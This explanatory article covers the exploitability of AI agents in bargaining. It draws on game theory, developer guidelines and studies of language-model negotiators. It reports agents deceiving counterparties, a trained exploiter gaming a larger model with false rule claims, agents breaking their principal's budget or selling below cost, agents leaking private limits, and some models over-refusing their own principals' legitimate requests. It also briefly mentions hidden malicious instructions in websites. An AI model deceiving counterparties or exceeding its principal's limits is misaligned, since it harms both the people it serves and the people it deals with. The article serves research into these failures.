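# Exploitable AI agents: conceding and extracting in markets, negotiation and diplomacy

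## What makes an AI agent exploitable, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as making offers or payments, on someone's behalf. Today it usually runs on a large language model. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the human or AI on the other side of the deal is its counterparty. An agent's exploitability is how much a counterparty can make it lose by taking advantage of its weaknesses. Game theory defines this quantity exactly for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Commerce and diplomacy are rarely like that, so researchers use several rougher measures for them.

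Most dealings between principals are mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want a sale but disagree about the price. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift towards such settings, from mostly cooperative exchanges between one user and one model to interactions among many agents serving many people. According to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, most systems with several agents still have a single principal directing them all, and mixed populations of agents with different principals are only beginning to appear.

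The difficulty remains even if each agent is loyal to its own principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents aligned with different actors can still come into conflict when those actors want different things. A perfectly loyal agent can also be bad at its job and lose its principal's money.

### A sale with $40 to divide

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no sale. The $40 gap is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) divides each gain by the surplus to get that side's share, so the buyer's share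 here is (100 − *p*)/40.

The Nash bargaining solution is a common reference point for a fair division. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In this sale the product is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60), which is 300 at a price of $90 and peaks at 400 at $80, where each side gains $20. In a simple sale like this one, the solution is an equal split. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule from four conditions: it treats identical parties alike, leaves no joint gain unclaimed, does not depend on the units used to measure gains, and stays the same when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses it as a descriptive baseline for bargaining between language models, not as a forecast of what ideal bargainers with private information would do.

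Suppose the buyer's agent opens by telling the seller that its principal can pay up to $100. The seller asks for $99 and the agent accepts. The buyer gains $1 and the seller gains $39, so the agent has cost its principal $19 compared with an equal split. The agent still followed its instructions, and a principal who checks only whether it kept to the budget will not notice the loss. The deal also meets the game-theoretic standard of individual rationality, which requires only that an agent never accept a price worse than its reservation price.

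### The exact definition, for zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value, which is the average payoff the first player gets when both sides play as well as possible. A player's worst-case opponent is one who plays the best response to that player's strategy. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define exploitability from these two quantities:

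exploitability = value of the game − payoff against the worst-case opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. One agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses half the rounds, ties a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. An opponent who always plays rock would only break even, and one who always plays scissors would lose on average, so paper is the agent's worst case and its exploitability is 0.25 points a round. Another agent, which plays each move a third of the time, has an exploitability of zero. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that optimal play in such games guarantees at least the value on average, whoever the opponent is.

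Language models are poor at this sort of randomising. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six current models a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one of the two matches. In equilibrium that player should still choose each option half the time, because an even mix stops the opponent from predicting the choice. All six models favoured the option with the bigger prize instead, choosing it in at least 95 percent of their replies when the prize was largest. In most of the replies that Foster read closely, the model worked out the equilibrium mix but then argued for a single option.

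Foster then offered the models a random-number generator and estimated what an opponent could still earn from their habits. The estimate used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best choice and the other half to score it. The opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Its gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Different people's agents may share habits if they run on the same model, so experience against one agent could help an opponent against others, though Foster leaves open whether opponents learn to do this.

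### Why the number does not carry over

Foster's percentages measure the opponent's gain. In a zero-sum game that is also the agent's loss, but the two can differ when both parties can gain. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's points first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
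|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. If only one of two cooperating players switches to defecting, the defector gains 2 points and the victim loses 3. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) also distinguishes gain from loss when scoring agents trained as exploiters: an exploiter's gain equals its victim's loss in repeated matching pennies, but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

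The worst case is also a poor measure of quality here. An agent that always defects never gets less than 1 point, and no strategy can guarantee more, so the zero-sum formula would give it a perfect score. But over repeated rounds with a partner willing to return cooperation, that agent would keep earning 1 point when it could have earned 3. In the bicycle sale, the worst possible seller for a buyer's agent is one who refuses every offer. The agent that would have paid $99 and the most skilled negotiator would both get nothing from that seller, so the formula would score them the same. A real seller has no reason to refuse every offer, since it would lose its own gain from the sale.

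In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) test their agents against particular opponents rather than giving an analytic worst-case guarantee, which they say "is not straightforward to define in general-sum games", where the total payoff is not fixed.

### What researchers measure instead

For bargaining, the usual substitute is the agent's share of the surplus, compared with the Nash bargaining solution. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When both sides knew both reservation prices, the buyers took between 50 and 56 percent of the surplus on average, which in the bicycle sale would mean a price between about $77 and $80. Their average counts a failed negotiation as zero, which is necessary because an agent that failed to close nine deals and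 took 90 percent of the surplus in the tenth would otherwise look like the best negotiator in the study. Testing a model against its own copy also doesn't show how it would fare against a stronger one.

An unequal split can also be a defensible benchmark. If delay hurts one side more than the other, bargaining theory gives the more patient side a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares results with a benchmark of this kind. When a patient buyer faced an impatient seller, the buyer took 70.9 percent of the surplus, which was more than an equal split but 20.5 percentage points below the benchmark. Any claim that an agent conceded too much therefore depends on which benchmark the researchers chose.

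Another approach is to train an exploiter and measure how much it takes. Piche and colleagues used a game in which two players repeatedly divide coins worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Each player privately knows a rock-paper-scissors hand that determines whose coins are worth more, and they exchange messages before making their claims. The researchers kept one player fixed, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. They then trained a much smaller model to play against it, rewarding the smaller model only for its own score. The small model did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their rewards widened from then on. When the researchers repeated the training against an agent that cooperates but punishes greedy claims, the exploiter found no profitable way to exploit it and learned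 to cooperate.

Unlike the refuse-everything seller, a trained exploiter pursues its own interest, which makes it a realistic threat. But a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak, so such tests are better at showing that an agent is exploitable than at showing that it is safe. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in that game, picking the most damaging opponent from a fixed set of ready-made bots uncovered, on average, 75.2 percent of the exploitability that purpose-trained exploiters found.

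Researchers can also put an agent among many others and average its payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoopEval* that performance in general-sum games can only be measured relative to some population. They matched six models against one another in four social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma in which individual incentives undermine the common good. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In one-off games, the older GPT-4o averaged −0.13, while the other five models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

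An agent's average score against a population of opponents is reliable only while that population stays the same. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), on an agent for the board game Diplomacy, warns that a highly exploitable agent may do well at first and badly once human players adapt to it. The researchers therefore also trained an opponent against their agent and had expert players face six copies of it at once. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, GPT-4o's score fell to −0.34. Rankings can also mislead. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld observes that an agent ranked against its own opponents can climb by hurting them, even if doing so lowers its own score. He proposes dividing the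 entrants into two pools, having each play only against the other, and ranking the pools separately.

### Choice, incompetence and deception

These scores do not show why an agent conceded. The agent that paid $99 for the bicycle may have had a principal who wanted it that afternoon and did not care about the price. It may not have realized that revealing its limit would encourage the seller to charge that much. Or the seller may have invented a rival bidder at $98. In each case the agent loses $19 relative to the equal split, but the first case needs no remedy and the other two need different ones.

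An agent may choose to concede because of its principal's instructions or its training. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) suggests that agents trained where everyone can gain will be easier to exploit than agents trained in zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways others can abuse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason. An agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma is altruistic, but few people would deploy it. The foundation wants agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present.

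An AI agent can seem kind when it is only reasoning poorly. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, yet GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-off dilemmas. In its written reasoning, it sometimes noted that one action was better whatever the others did, but it still submitted a random choice to "stay unpredictable", which helps in rock-paper-scissors but has no value in a single prisoner's dilemma.

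To study deception, Miceli-Barone and colleagues told one agent in a sale both sides' reservation prices and gave the other only a range for its counterparty's. A separate model graded the transcripts from 0 to 4. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The uninformed side still took more than half the surplus with all five models, so credulity did not lead to losses in this experiment. It did in the coin game, where the trained exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Accepting a false claim about the rules of rock-paper-scissors suggests that the model lacked competence as well as being deceived.

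To tell such causes apart, the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing separate properties of agents instead of running whole scenarios and counting how often the agents cooperate. It groups these properties into five clusters and does not claim the list is complete.

| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences (such as spite), impartiality, temporal discount factor |
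| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, trustworthiness assessment, self-awareness, baseline assumptions about unknown agents |
| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Accountability, normative competence, normative compliance, third-party sanctioning, establishment of institutions |
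| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality and decision theory, identifying equilibria, Pareto improvements (changes that help someone and harm nobody), coalition assessment, exploitability |

The foundation defines exploitability with two questions: how easily other agents can exploit this one, and whether it protects itself or imposes costs on exploiters. The second question covers conduct as well as losses, so an agent does not pass just because it was lucky enough to meet counterparties who did not exploit it. Many of the properties overlap; for example, an agent that assumes strangers are honest will be easier to exploit. The foundation also distinguishes capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), so an agent that could drive a hard bargain but declines to is a different case from one that could not.

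The foundation's warning about strategic incompetence is based on this distinction. If agents cooperate in an experiment because they are bad at pursuing their goals, evaluators may wrongly take the result as evidence of safe behaviour. Such evidence could also quickly become outdated. In Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, every model newer than GPT-4o defected almost without exception in one-off dilemmas, so GPT-4o's record would have been misleading as a guide to how those models behave.

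## What is the case for agents that concede, and what is the case for agents that extract?

An agent that gave up $19 on a bicycle may or may not have been right to do so. An agent concedes when it gives up part of the surplus, or some other resource, to its counterparty. It extracts when it uses skill, information, pressure or deceit to take more than a fair share, which in the bicycle sale means more than half of the $40 surplus. It can also do neither, by insisting on an equal split. Several of the usual arguments for toughness support only insisting on an equal split, not extraction.

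### A softer offer closes more deals

An agent that asks for too much may end up with nothing. Suppose the buyer's agent can pay up to $100 but does not know the lowest price the seller will accept, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100. The agent makes one final offer, and the seller accepts if it is at least that much. The table gives average gains, counting a failed sale as zero.

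| Offer | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 25% | $7.50 | $1.25 | $8.75 |
| $80 | 50% | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| $90 | 75% | $7.50 | $11.25 | $18.75 |
| $100 | 100% | $0.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Raising the offer from $70 to $80 doubles the chance of a sale and helps both sides, so even a selfish principal should want that concession. Raising it again to $90 closes more deals and increases the combined gain, but offers above $80 benefit sellers at the principal's expense. At $90, the buyer's average gain is $2.50 lower than at $80, while the seller's is $6.25 higher.

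A hard bargainer would answer that real negotiations have several rounds, so the agent can open at $65 and raise its offer only if it has to. That works on a seller who takes the first acceptable offer, but one who expects the price to rise will wait, and the delay hurts both sides.

Concessions can also build goodwill. Suppose a shop buys one bicycle a month from the same supplier, at a price that leaves each side $20 better off. If the shop's agent extracts another $15 this month and the supplier stops dealing with the shop, the shop is worse off by the end of next month. But goodwill helps only if the counterparty remembers and has more business to offer, and both conditions may be missing when two strangers' agents haggle once over a used bicycle. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, uses a simulation by Nicky Case in which different strategies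 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and evolve. Which strategies succeed in the simulation depends heavily on the environment.

An AI model deals with far more people than a human negotiator does, so its reputation matters more. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith argue that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that looks justified in one conversation can damage people's trust in all the later ones. This argument for honesty does not carry over to price. A reputation for never lying saves both sides trouble, because people don't have to check everything the model tells them, but if they learn that it always gives way on price, they can exploit it.

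### Whose losses count

When an agent wins more than an equal split, the counterparty gets that much less, and their combined wealth doesn't change. Concern for the counterparty is therefore a weak reason to concede to everyone, but a much better reason to concede to someone who is poor, confused, or without a capable agent of their own.

But an agent seldom knows which of the two people needs the money more, and if it guesses, it is giving away its principal's money without asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a related reason for not training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer whose model decided how much each stranger deserved from a sale would be in much the same position.

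### What an agent owes its principal

People who hire an estate agent to sell a house expect the agent to try for a good price, and the law imposes similar duties on many human agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that gets them good deals over one that always puts the common good first.

The duty of effort also requires candour. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is holding back. By that standard, an agent may refuse to pressure a frightened seller if it tells its principal, but it may not secretly pay an extra $10 and report that it got the best price available.

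But an employee's duty to work hard does not include lying for the employer. The principal also does not always want the lowest price. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to look beyond the literal request to a person's final goals and unstated standards, and a buyer who will need the seller to repair the bicycle next year may be happy to pay $85.

The foundation's curriculum also has an exercise on inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that developers could train into their agents. Students have to explain why AI companies would avoid doing this without outside pressure and agreements between companies. One likely answer is that a company acting alone would sell agents that lose money to other companies' agents.

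### Yielding attracts demands

An agent that concedes under pressure gives the most to whoever pushes hardest. If a buying agent settles at $80 with sellers who propose an equal split and at $95 with sellers who bluff and threaten, it pays the least scrupulous sellers $15 more for using those tactics. This weakens part of the moral case for conceding, because the extra money may not go to anyone who needs or deserves it.

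A concession can also bring new demands when other people hear about it. A shop threatened with a malicious review that would cost it $200 might sensibly pay $50 to stop it, if no more demands followed. If four more people hear of the payment and make the same threat, and the shop pays each of them $50, it will have paid $250 in total. Refusing the first demand would have cost $200 and might have deterred the others. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict between AI agents could take.

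This argument is weaker for private, one-off deals, because a concession that nobody else hears about sets no precedent. Where it holds, it justifies refusing to give in to pressure. An agent can insist on $80 with every seller, however much they bluff, without taking more than half the surplus from any of them. Strategies such as tit-for-tat, which answers defection with defection, go further and punish the other side.

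### Schelling on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by going beyond firmness and giving up their own freedom to compromise. If the buyer's agent can prove that it cannot pay more than $65, the seller has to choose between gaining $5 and nothing. A seller who cares only about the money takes the $5, and the buyer gains $35 instead of $20.

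Schelling saw that a principal can commit to a position by sending an agent to negotiate. The principal can give the agent instructions that are very hard to change and let the other side see them, or can send somebody with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

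The seller can use the same tactic by committing to take no less than $95. If both sides commit, no price satisfies both and they lose the whole $40. The table lists the buyer's gain first.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits to $95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays flexible** | $20, $20 | $5, $35 |
| **Buyer commits to $65** | $35, $5 | $0, $0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game chicken. Committing is the better choice against a flexible counterparty, but against a committed one it is better to give way and take the $5. In a large population of agents that must each decide before they meet, committing pays better when fewer than three quarters of the others commit, and flexibility pays better above that share. At three quarters, no agent can gain by switching, yet 56 percent of meetings end without a sale, which wastes the surplus, and every agent averages $8.75. If all of them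 had stayed flexible, they would have averaged $20.

Commitment also goes wrong when an agent misjudges the other side. If the seller's true limit is $70, a buyer committed to $65 loses a sale that would have gained the two of them $30 in total. The commitment is better than a sure gain of $20 from an equal split only if the seller gives in more than 57 percent of the time. Hammond and colleagues name rigidity and mistaken commitments as a risk of advanced agents, and they suggest keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' power to commit. Either remedy would also weaken the tactic, because a seller who knows that a person can overrule the agent has a reason to hold out until that person steps in.

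An agent can make firm commitments without being greedy. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they think rules can be useful when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. For example, an agent can commit to never conceding more because of a threat and still offer everyone an equal split.

### When both sides can send a tougher agent

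Economists have also studied strategic delegation, in which rivals each choose the incentives of the agent they send. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), analyzed owners who hire managers to run competing firms. The owners want only profit, but they can earn more of it by also rewarding their managers for something else.

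Take two firms that sell the same product. They choose their quantities, *q*₁ and *q*₂, at the same time, and the price falls by $1 for every unit that either of them adds. The highest price anyone would pay is $30 above the cost of making a unit, so each unit earns a margin of 30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Firm 1's profit is its quantity times that margin:

profit₁ = *q*₁ × (30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

If the owners run the firms themselves, firm 1's best reply to firm 2's quantity, *q*₂, is to make (30 − *q*₂)/2 units, and firm 2's best reply follows the same formula. Both firms are making their best reply only when each makes 10 units. The margin is then $10 per unit, and each firm earns $100.

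Now let the owner of firm 1 hire a manager and judge that manager on profit plus a credit of *t* dollars for every unit sold. The manager behaves as if each unit cost *t* dollars less to make, and so produces more. The owner of firm 2 sees this and cuts back, because extra output would push the price down further. The quantities settle at

*q*₁ = 10 + 2*t*/3 and *q*₂ = 10 − *t*/3

and the margin falls to 10 − *t*/3. Firm 1's profit, leaving out the manager's pay, peaks when *t* is 7.5. It then makes 15 units at a margin of $7.50 and earns $112.50. Its rival makes 7.5 units and earns $56.25.

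If both owners hire managers, each chooses the best credit given the other's, and both choose $6 a unit. Each firm then makes 12 units at a margin of $6 and earns $72. The next table lists owner 1's profit first and assumes that, before setting the credit, each owner knows whether the other has hired a manager.

| | Owner 2 does not delegate | Owner 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 does not delegate** | $100, $100 | $56.25, $112.50 |
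| **Owner 1 delegates** | $112.50, $56.25 | $72, $72 |

Each owner earns more by delegating, whether or not the other does. Delegating earns $112.50 instead of $100 if the other owner doesn't delegate, and $72 instead of $56.25 if the other does. So both delegate, and each ends up $28 poorer than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves are the instructions owners give their agents. It is harsher than chicken because an owner who faces a tough rival still gains by being tough in return.

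Customers gain $88, more than the $56 the owners lose between them, because total output rises from 20 units to 24 and the price drops by $4. If the firms had limited output to 7.5 units each, they would both have earned $112.50 at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues class that kind of cooperation as collusion, a failure in its own right. Anyone arguing for agents that concede to each other therefore has to consider who else is harmed. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, no third party benefits when two tough agents fail to agree.

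The result holds only if the rival can see the manager's instructions. If the rival didn't know about the $7.50 credit, it would keep making 10 units. Firm 1's manager would make 13.75, and the firm would earn about $86, less than if its owner had never hired anyone. The instructions must also be binding. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, firm 1's owner could earn the most, about $127, by cancelling the credit and making 11.25 units. A rival that expects the owner to do this has no reason to cut back so far.

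These conditions fit AI agents only in part. A principal's instructions are usually in a private prompt, and a seller has little reason to believe an agent that just announces a $65 cap. But counterparties may learn how a widely used model tends to behave, from experience or from what its developer publishes. The incentive to send a tougher agent may therefore affect which model people choose more than what they privately tell it. Only experiments can show whether telling an agent to be dominant or warm improves results, though.

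A tough agent isn't always the best one to send, either. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with differing products compete on price, owners prefer managers who care less about sales. Such managers keep prices high, which encourages the rival to raise its own.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers already have to decide some of this, because their models deal with people and agents they do not represent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates the principals Claude acts for from other parties whose interests it should weigh. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, perhaps another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests". It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them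 with suspicion if they prove adversarial or ill-intentioned. It need not follow their instructions, and if a seller's message contains a command, Claude should treat the command as information about the seller.

The honesty standard is stricter than in much human bargaining. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", although it may decline to reveal its opinions. Honesty is not one of Anthropic's hard constraints, which are absolute limits, but the company wants it to work almost like one. For the bicycle buyer's agent, this most naturally means that it may keep its $100 limit to itself but may not claim that the limit is $70 or invent another seller. Anthropic thus forbids extraction by deceit, but its passage on negotiation does not define a fair share of the surplus, so it does not rule out an honest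 agent taking 90 percent. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, which puts the person giving the instructions first. The other values extend to outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following the relevant social and professional norms, while harm minimisation includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. A sale clearly affects the counterparty. But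 professional norms allow a good deal of hard bargaining, so these values probably restrict an agent's methods more than the price it may seek.

OpenAI also treats outsiders as a possible danger to the principal. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website, and listed the problem under misaligned goals. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. He also points to a new instruction that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would presumably stop an agent that may not lie to a seller from using another agent to lie.

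The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant under contract, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the client has accepted. Under that rule, an agent could not exceed its budget, but it could still pay $99 for the bicycle. In the same update, OpenAI told agents to limit and disclose the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved this principle from the top level of authority to the user level, where users can explicitly override it.

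Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action and Anthropic's as a description of good character. He complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Bargaining produces many difficult cases, such as when an agent happens to learn that the seller has to raise the money by tonight. Neither company promises that its models will behave as written. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

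## How do language-model agents lose money in a negotiation?

Agents can lose their principal's money by revealing the budget, accepting the first price within it, letting the opening price influence the final one, or making concessions without getting anything in return. They may also break their principal's limit or haggle for too long. Most of the evidence comes from simulated sales, although in Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees.

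Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, looked for most of these failures in a single experiment. They collected 100 real products (electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate) with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate their wholesale prices. The buyer's and seller's agents both saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale price and only the buyer's agent saw the budget. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could within the budget, and the seller's agent had to get the highest price it could without selling below wholesale.

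Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles, against each other and against copies of themselves. The experiment used 50 sampled products, each at five budgets: 20 percent above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, and 20 percent below wholesale. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so a good agent would walk away. Much stronger models have since replaced all nine, so the results are more useful for understanding how agents fail than for estimating how often today's agents fail.

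### Revealing the budget

Zhu and colleagues told the buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Many revealed it anyway when the seller's agent asked early in the conversation. The seller's agent then aimed for that price, even if it was above retail, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting. When the budget was high, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price, but the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. For a Toyota Camry in the dataset that retails at $26,995, a buyer whose agent revealed the highest budget could have overpaid by up to $5,399.

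Sellers' agents can make the same mistake. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks $15,000 for a used car, would accept $12,000, and wants her agent to keep that minimum private. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

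Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks of this kind, in which the other side probed for information or applied pressure. Nine usually resisted while still doing what their principals asked, but as a group they leaked private information in 12 percent of conversations on the main test set and 18 percent on a set of new tasks. Another three leaked in 3 percent or fewer but refused many legitimate requests, including some from their own principals. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for phone disputes such as bill negotiations.

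### Accepting the first price within budget

An agent can treat its budget as a target even when it keeps the budget secret. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers' agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer within it. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. Part of that gap probably arises because a buyer with little money can only afford a heavily discounted product. But the agents had instructions to seek the lowest price at every budget, so a wealthy principal who tells an agent the budget may pay more for no good reason.

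Some sellers' agents were also too eager to close deals. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models completed many sales at thin margins, while GPT-4.1 balanced price against the chance of a sale and made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but lost too many sales to benefit. In one comparison, every pairing of models completed the same 39 purchases. On those purchases, three weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 got prices 7 to 14 percent lower than DeepSeek-R1 got when selling to a copy of itself. As buyers, the same three paid only 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

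An agent can therefore reach agreement often and still bargain poorly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which an agent haggles over a price with a simulated counterparty that follows fixed rules. Thirteen models each went through 1,800 negotiations. When a deal was possible, twelve of the models reached one at least 95 percent of the time. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest rate, 99.9 percent, but took only 52 percent of the surplus on average. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed slightly less often and took 69 percent. On the $40 surplus of the bicycle sale, that difference would be about $7.

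GPT-4o-mini closed only 52 percent of the possible deals and took 19 percent of the surplus. It did worse than simple scripts that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards their limit with each offer.

### Following the opening price

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) tested it by having the seller's agent open high. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's agent opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. When it opened at $2,850 instead, it settled at $2,400, which was $250 higher. In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4o buyers reported being more satisfied after a high opening, even though they agreed to higher prices. An agent's reported satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that it got a good deal. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length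 before answering, got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of the 50 cases.

Buyers can benefit from making the first offer too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer's agent went first.

But the advantage of opening may come from the bargaining rules rather than from anchoring. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain by alternating offers. In the shortest version, one agent made a single offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When both agents knew both reservation prices, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97 percent of the surplus if they made the offer and less than 1 percent if the buyer made it. Game theory predicts almost exactly this, because the responder gains nothing by refusing.

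With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took about 75 percent when they opened and 33 percent when they responded. The opener still had an advantage unrelated to anchoring, because it also made the last offer, in the fifth message. When negotiations reached that offer, GPT-5.1 openers demanded a larger share than before in 76.5 percent of cases.

### Breaking the principal's limit

An agent that pays $99 for the bicycle stays within its $100 limit, but some agents break theirs. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which Zhu and colleagues' agents did so.

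| Model | As buyer, paid over budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers' agents overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price. At those budgets, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in nearly 20 percent of negotiations on average. Overspending therefore hurts the people who can least afford it. Low budgets also put pressure on sellers' agents. When the buyer's budget was below the wholesale price, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5 percent of the time.

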